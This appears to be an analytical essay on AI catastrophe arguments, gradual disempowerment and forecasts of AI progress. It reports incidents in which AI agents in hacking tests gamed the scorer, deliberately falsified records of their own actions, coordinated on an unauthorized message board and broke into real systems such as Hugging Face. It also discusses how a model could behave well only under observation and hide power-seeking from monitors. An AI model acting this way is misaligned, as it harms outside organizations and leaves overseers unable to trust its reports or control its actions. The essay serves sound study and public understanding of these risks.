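Step-by-step estimates have a known weakness, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the final estimate. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can assign a probability of at most 53% to a six-step argument and 12% to a twenty-step argument, however good the evidence is.

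People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. When Carlsmith asks whether AI could disempower humanity, he is asking about a world where alignment has proved hard, warnings have failed and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low an estimate.

The conclusion could be true even if one of the steps is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith accepts this and describes estimates built on his six claims as lower bounds.

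A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but adds another way for it to be wrong. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group of forecasters estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations. Another group estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break of any kind.

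Carlsmith felt uneasy about his own account for a similar reason. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it.

Writing out the steps makes the reader count the conditions, which guards against being persuaded by a good story. Surveys that ask for a single probability of extinction lack this safeguard. To check whether using too many steps had distorted the estimate, Carlsmith tried the argument with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave the agreement little weight because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six claims.

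Other writers divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that AI systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. That division is useful for judging experiments, since a system could have the wrong goal and never seek power. Carlsmith's 5% is best read as a record of what he doubted in 2021. He doubted the claims about difficulty and disempowerment more than the claim about timing, which is more useful to know than the total.

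### Losing power without a takeover

Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes in which misaligned power-seeking is not the main cause. One is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. In outline, the threat model runs:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, and companies, governments and media organizations hand more of their work to it for ordinary reasons.
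2. These institutions come to need people less, whether as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or audiences.
3. People lose influence, because much of it came from being needed.
4. The losses reinforce one another. For instance, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that speed up the replacement of workers.
5. When people want to reverse the process, they no longer have the means.

Bales and colleagues note that people may voluntarily give up significant power to AI because it is useful. Their example is a military that hands control of its drones to AI. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving the problem in Carlsmith's difficulty claim would not be enough to prevent it.

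Economists could check some of the steps by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages. If AI took over much more of the work and both shares held steady, the argument would be weaker. The last step is the least certain. People might use their votes to protect their position while they still can. Or the owners of the AI might keep their power while everyone else loses theirs, which would be extreme inequality but not the disempowerment of humanity.

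The earlier arrival of advanced AI would mainly affect when this process starts. How long the rest would take depends on how quickly institutions adopt AI and whether voters and governments resist.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some claims about misalignment can already be compared with events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own to carry out a task. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In August, Greenblatt (2026) summarized the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

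The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, each in a separate environment. One decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board, which OpenAI had not authorized. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted there, and they soon found a way to cheat on the whole test. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated, and much of what they did next was meant to get around this. They tried to manipulate the scorer and the records of their own actions. Some deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others. Between July 7 and July 13 about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

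The investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some sought the solutions to particular tasks, or access that the whole group could use. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and at least one recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

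The argument about power-seeking predicts this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had not asked the agents to break into another company, but hundreds of them did so because it seemed to help with their task. The incident is a reason to raise Carlsmith's difficulty figure, but it is hard to say by how much, because a hacking test gives agents an obvious reason to think about hacking. The investigators also estimated that the intended method could not work on 30% to 40% of the test's target programs, and an impossible task makes an agent more likely to cheat. Finally, the agents were pursuing only a good score, which is a much smaller aim than lasting control over people.

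The investigation covered only one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after July 13. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or the full extent of the breach. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not run experiments on it. They read the transcripts mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a small part in the incident. In at least one case, an AI reader's account understated how deceptive an agent had been. The finding that agents rarely meant to deceive people is therefore less reliable than the counts.

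Anthropic's models have behaved similarly, which makes it harder to blame one company's training. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, covers a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but no longer does so as standard practice.

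Anthropic had reported four other cases in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has made a factual error, so these cases are weaker evidence of misalignment.

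Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of them, based on signs of internet access, and in the rest a model may never have had the opportunity to misbehave. Four in 481 million therefore can't be taken as the rate at which models misbehave when they have the chance.

### A low risk, and the reason it is low

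Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to exist undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document.

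METR reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training to make the models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

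The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's agreement rests mainly on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe, rather than on the view that they would not cause one if they could. That reassurance lasts only until the models become more capable, and they are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's agreement is therefore poor evidence against Carlsmith's difficulty claim, which is about what more capable systems would do.

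Anthropic lists some of the same problems among the limitations of its own case. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. They might also recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass many of the checks Anthropic relies on.

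### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Nobody has yet described in convincing detail how misbehaviour of the kind seen in July would lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith lists things that could help a misaligned system gain power, such as money, hired or coerced workers, political influence, new technology, weapons, and cooperation among its copies. The list does not give the order in which a system would acquire them or what would stop people from interfering. He concedes that a world struggling with widespread failures of this kind is "difficult to analyze in any detail".

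One thing the July agents lacked was a lasting aim. They were trying to pass a test, and power over people would have been little use to them once the test was over. A takeover seems to need systems whose aims persist from one task to the next, or very many systems whose short-lived aims push in the same direction. Researchers could look for either in more capable models.

More than 7% of the July agents' transcripts contained false records that the agents had deliberately produced, but the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. Carlsmith's more worrying case is a system that behaves well for a long time because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk of being caught. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, since successful hiding would look the same as good behaviour. An investigator would need a way to detect a system's aims other than watching what it does.

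AI systems also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Carlsmith suggests that a system could get people's help by paying, persuading or threatening them, and notes that developing new technology may require laboratories, workers and time. No one knows how long a system would remain dependent, or whether people would use that time to shut it down.

Finally, people would have to repeatedly fail to correct the problem. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved in the July incident, and the UK institute changed how it runs tests. Carlsmith expects larger failures to bring stronger responses, including recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power. But he thinks correction could still fail, because AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure, and careful developers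 might lose ground to careless ones if safe systems cost more or do less.

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment has to cover all of this. Someone who thinks correction will nearly always work might estimate 4% instead, which would lower Carlsmith's original total to about 0.5%. The incidents so far cannot show which estimate is closer, because both apply only once damage has reached a trillion dollars, and no incident has come close to that.

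## Judging whether recent progress brings the date nearer

Many people answer Ng by denying his first premise, that the AI in question is distant. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, argued that what now counts as a long timeline would once have counted as short. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. A 2016 post took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance by 2036, the same estimate Karnofsky gave that year. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested such AI would come in the next 30 years or so, and that bias, surveillance and poor working conditions deserved attention instead. By 2025, Toner found, industry leaders and traditional sceptics were giving dates between three and twenty years away.

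Forethought cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with a long timeline today. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Some sceptics, including Ng, have changed their views less.

This answer defeats one version of the objection, that nobody who knows the field expects human-level AI for generations. It does not show that the experts were right to revise their forecasts. Many of them talk mainly to one another, and some run companies that profit from excitement about AI. A commenter on Toner's post thought the change was confined to tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that people in tech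 might not know the latest physics.

### The length of task AI can finish

METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, also runs the best-known measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system takes.

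From 2019 to 2024 the horizon of the best model doubled about every seven months. The pace then picked up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought that a horizon of eight hours was possible by that August, and it had not happened. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached just under 12 hours, or 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. (Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra are the same two numbers, rounded, so it may have attached them to the wrong model.)

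Suppose the horizon keeps doubling from that 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. The horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 at the historical pace and in summer 2027 at the 2025 pace, a difference of only about nine months. If the trend continues, the date is early at either pace, so the harder question is what a month-long horizon would mean.

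It would still fall short of human-level AI. Half the attempts would fail, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much human work lacks. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, was more cautious about a harder target. It suggested that if trends held, in under a decade AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months.

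### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work. A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%, so Epoch AI combines many. Because several models have taken the same tests, it can estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Scores can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests, as long as harder ones exist.

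In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest so far. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a five-point gain would take a little over four months. This one took about two months. But scores rise in jumps as companies release models, so one fast gain is weak evidence about the underlying pace.

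The index can help show how fast AI is improving, but not how much improvement is still needed, because no score on it corresponds to human-level AI. If progress has permanently doubled in speed, the remaining time halves, whatever it was. Someone who thought human-level AI was 10 years away at the old pace should now expect it in 5, and someone who thought it was 200 years away should expect it in 100.

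### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

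METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this finding applies to well-specified tasks. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and included models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date these models by the day most Anthropic employees got access. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

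| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. The 1.4 is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If those scores were too low, the 1.9 overstates the speed-up. METR also warned that the models were scoring near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

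Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), notes that someone who saw only the public scores could conclude that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal scores, which cover unreleased models, rule out that reading. The result also went against expectations. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as what METR's circle wanted to see.

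#### The share due to AI

METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI was not yet contributing highly significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

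Outsiders can check very little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore has some support for the claim that progress doubled, but has to rely on METR's judgment about what caused the doubling and how long it could last.

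Mowshowitz thinks the redactions suggest that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. METR also had reasons to be tactful. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies by criticizing redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

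Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction as METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

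### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her argument is that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than two times for progress as a whole to double. It has four steps:

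1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Training compute did not speed up, so better methods must supply the whole gain.
2. To double the total, methods must therefore improve more than twice as fast. If they supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for error by using 2 to 3.
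3. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computing. If experimental computing stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need even more help to maintain it, perhaps 10 times as much labour as without AI.

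She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the building. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. She also says that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The match with the staff reports is weaker support than it appears. Staff gave those figures through emoji reactions to Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had given little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

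Tadepalli first used a figure of 7 times for the speed-up in an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he calculates that if AI really made each researcher 7 times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree to either trade.

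OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, and it should be, since the question left out any help GPT-5.2 already gave and concerned a different company. But a figure near 1.3 would leave most of Anthropic's doubling unexplained.

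#### The missing computing power

Tadepalli suggests that the rest may come from experimental computing, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that trains models, but not in experimental computing. Cotra's third step assumes that experimental computing stayed on trend. Tadepalli argues that this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas to test would want to give them more computing power.

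He uses a model of Greenblatt's, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45. If experimental computing grows to twice its trend level, methods improve about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). Overall progress is only about 1.24 times as fast, because methods are only part of it. A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), calculated that allowing for this extra computing brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

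This argument depends on what a sensible company would do, so figures for Anthropic's spending on experiments could confirm or refute it. Even if he is right, progress has sped up. The cause matters to the forecast because a company can keep increasing its computing power faster than the trend only while it can find the money and chips, whereas research labour from AI gets cheaper and better as the models improve.

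Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose public models lagged well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring but were competitive again by November. If better internal models decided the race, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still be weaker.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Cotra's date of about a year comes from what she calls a naive extrapolation, and it holds only if the acceleration compounds. In the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Suppose that human-level AI needs another ten years of progress at the old pace, divided into five steps of two years each. With no further acceleration, each step takes one year, so all five take five years. If each step takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 3.7 years. If each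 takes half as long as the one before, they take less than a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI keeps improving itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. He updates strongly on the first question because AI is improving faster, and already speeding up research more, than he expected. He updates only moderately on the second, after dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

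The first stage is how much research labour a company gains from a more capable model. If METR is right, the gain was much larger than he would have expected from two years of progress, so he thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

Next, extra labour has to produce extra research even when computing power does not grow faster. Some economists think it barely would, because researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Davidson first wrote in the post that METR's finding ruled out such views, but six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme of them. He finds it more plausible that computing power becomes the limit later, once progress is several times faster than today, and a doubling cannot test that. Many new methods may also work only in much larger models, in which case researchers would have to wait for the hardware however clever they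 were.

At the last stage, extra research has to produce better models. Davidson revised his estimate for this stage slightly upward because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should make a larger revision, because easier progress would then have to explain more of the speed-up, unless hiring or experimental computing also grew faster. Tadepalli believes that experimental computing did.

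Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way". But he does not think the danger depends on an explosion. In the earlier version, he wrote that full automation of AI research would by itself make progress two to three times faster, "and we can't handle that".

### From AI research to everything else

Human-level AI would have to do other kinds of work besides AI research. Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines have usually doubted that automating AI research would quickly lead to broad superhuman ability, because that also requires things AI research cannot supply, such as data from other fields. He says METR's report contains no evidence that should change their minds.

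Patel (2026), a podcaster, takes the opposite view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He then expects automated research to produce enough progress in a single year for AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

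Tadepalli slightly understates what METR measured, because AECI, like Epoch's index, combines many benchmarks. A faster rise on it is therefore evidence about more than AI research. But METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to broader real-world work. A model can improve quickly at problems with checkable answers and slowly at managing a hospital or judging which research question is worth asking. Patel's forecast depends on automated researchers closing that gap, which nobody has yet seen them do.

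### How far to revise an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It uses the probability someone held before seeing the evidence and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In this example, the claim is that human-level AI will exist by the end of 2031, and the evidence is METR's finding.

Someone who started at 10% had odds of 1 to 9. Suppose they think METR had a 40% chance of finding such a speed-up if human-level AI is that near, and a 10% chance if it is not. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 9, and the probability rises to 4/13, or 31%. If they instead put the chances at 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 14%. A ratio of 2.25 would give 20%, the working distribution's figure for transformative AI by 2031.

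None of the people in this dispute has published a ratio for this claim, so the figures below are inferred from how strongly each person argues.

| | Ratio that fits the argument | 10% becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 4 or more | 31% or more | An AI-driven doubling would be rare if human-level AI were far off, because such a speed-up tends to compound |
| Davidson | 2 to 4 | 18% to 31% | AI research is nearer to full automation, but computing power could still slow what follows |
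| Tadepalli | 1 to 1.5 | 10% to 14% | Experimental computing could produce much of the speed-up, and broad ability may not follow from faster AI research |

The disagreement is mostly about the second number in the ratio, the chance of seeing such a speed-up in a world where human-level AI is still far away. Tadepalli can easily imagine such a world, in which AI companies buy more computing power and their models improve quickly on well-specified tasks, but everything else takes decades. Cotra's argument makes that world less plausible, but it relies on AI's share of the speed-up and the absence of bottlenecks, neither of which outsiders can check. Until someone can check them, a ratio of about 2 seems more defensible than 4.

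Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that even the most aggressive of their earlier model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. How surprising the finding was does not settle the likelihood ratio, because very surprising evidence can change little if it was nearly as unlikely under one hypothesis as under the other. A surprise of that size may also mean that the model was wrong.

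The ratio also depends on what a person already knew. Mowshowitz revised his forecast only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months and he had already accounted for it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned against plans that assume more time than that, and also against plans that fail if AI takes longer.

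Likewise, the task-length trend, the Epoch index and METR's assessment are not three separate pieces of evidence, because they record much of the same progress. Someone who gave each a likelihood ratio of 4 and multiplied the ratios would raise a probability of 10% to 88%.

The rule can also lower an estimate. With chances of 40% and 10%, a finding of no speed-up would have had a ratio of 60 to 90, and should have lowered a 10% estimate to about 7%. Tadepalli suspects that people have been raising their estimates more readily than lowering them. Anyone who raised theirs in November can check by asking whether they would have lowered it if METR had found no speed-up.

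Both 14% and 31% are moderate probabilities, so a person who started at 10% can reject the premise that human-level AI is too distant to matter without settling the dispute over the ratio. Someone who started at 1% would reach only about 4% with a ratio of 4, and would need a ratio of 11 to reach 10%. Figures for the computing Anthropic uses for experiments could move the ratio either way. Evidence that models are improving as fast at work without a checkable answer as they are on benchmarks could also move it.

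## Reading the forecasts and deciding how far to trust them

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and most people take theirs from a published forecast, but these forecasts differ widely. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Some of this gap is disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because the groups are dating different events.

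### The main forecasts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. More than 1,000 researchers answered the next survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) highlights that survey's estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

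The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. It also includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the name by doing exceptionally well in a forecasting tournament on world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

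Toby Ord gave his own distribution in the essay Forethought published in the spring. The AI Futures Project's figures come from the update that Lifland and colleagues published on November 10, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Those forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
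| The same survey | October 2023 | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | If before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | If before 2100: 50% by 2047 |
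| Toby Ord | Spring 2026 | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | About 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

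Other methods give dates between these extremes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models of growth in computing power both centred on the 2030s.

The LEAP dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities for those dates by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. That chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may not describe the same person, but saying that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would still overstate what they predicted.

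The experts on the same panel look much less conservative in their answers to another question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which grades technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Since agriculture is one of the benchmarks in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, the experts' answers amount to roughly a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040. That is not very far from Ord's 50% by 2038. A few high answers can pull up an average, but the comparison suggests that many panellists expect AI to change the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

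### How much the question matters

The 2023 survey shows how strongly wording affects the answer. Its date for when machines could automate "all occupations" is 69 years later than its date for when they could outperform people at "every possible task". But occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task could do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

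*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But the question asked when occupations would become automatable, which does not require any employer to automate them. Differences between the respondents probably don't explain the gap either, because the survey assigns its questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents may imagine an abstract machine when they read about tasks, and a nurse or a judge when they read about occupations. Whatever the cause, many of them cannot have had a settled date in mind when they answered.

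The forecasts also changed a great deal between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. The median date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both shifts were smaller than the gap between the answers to the two wordings.

One response is to pool the questions and report a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and gets a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The same underlying answers would lead someone who read only the headline about tasks to put the chance by the late 2040s at 50%, and someone who read this summary to put it at 20%.

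Forecasts depend on who is asked, even when the wording of the question is fixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who had made predictions about AI for that year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before the median in the 2023 survey. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who are already worried about AI are probably more likely to make forecasts about it.

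Similar dates can also hide a change of view. Experts who answered a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can do most human professions. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave roughly the same date, but the term now meant machines that beat people at every task, which is much harder to achieve.

Some forecasts leave the event undefined. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report, which makes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later, ended its 2026 list with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report gave no definition, so nobody can say how the prediction will be graded. The report counted two of its previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

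### Forecasts that came true late, or not at all

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Simon and Newell were among the best-informed people in the world about AI, so a forecaster's expertise in the field is not enough reason to accept the date they give.

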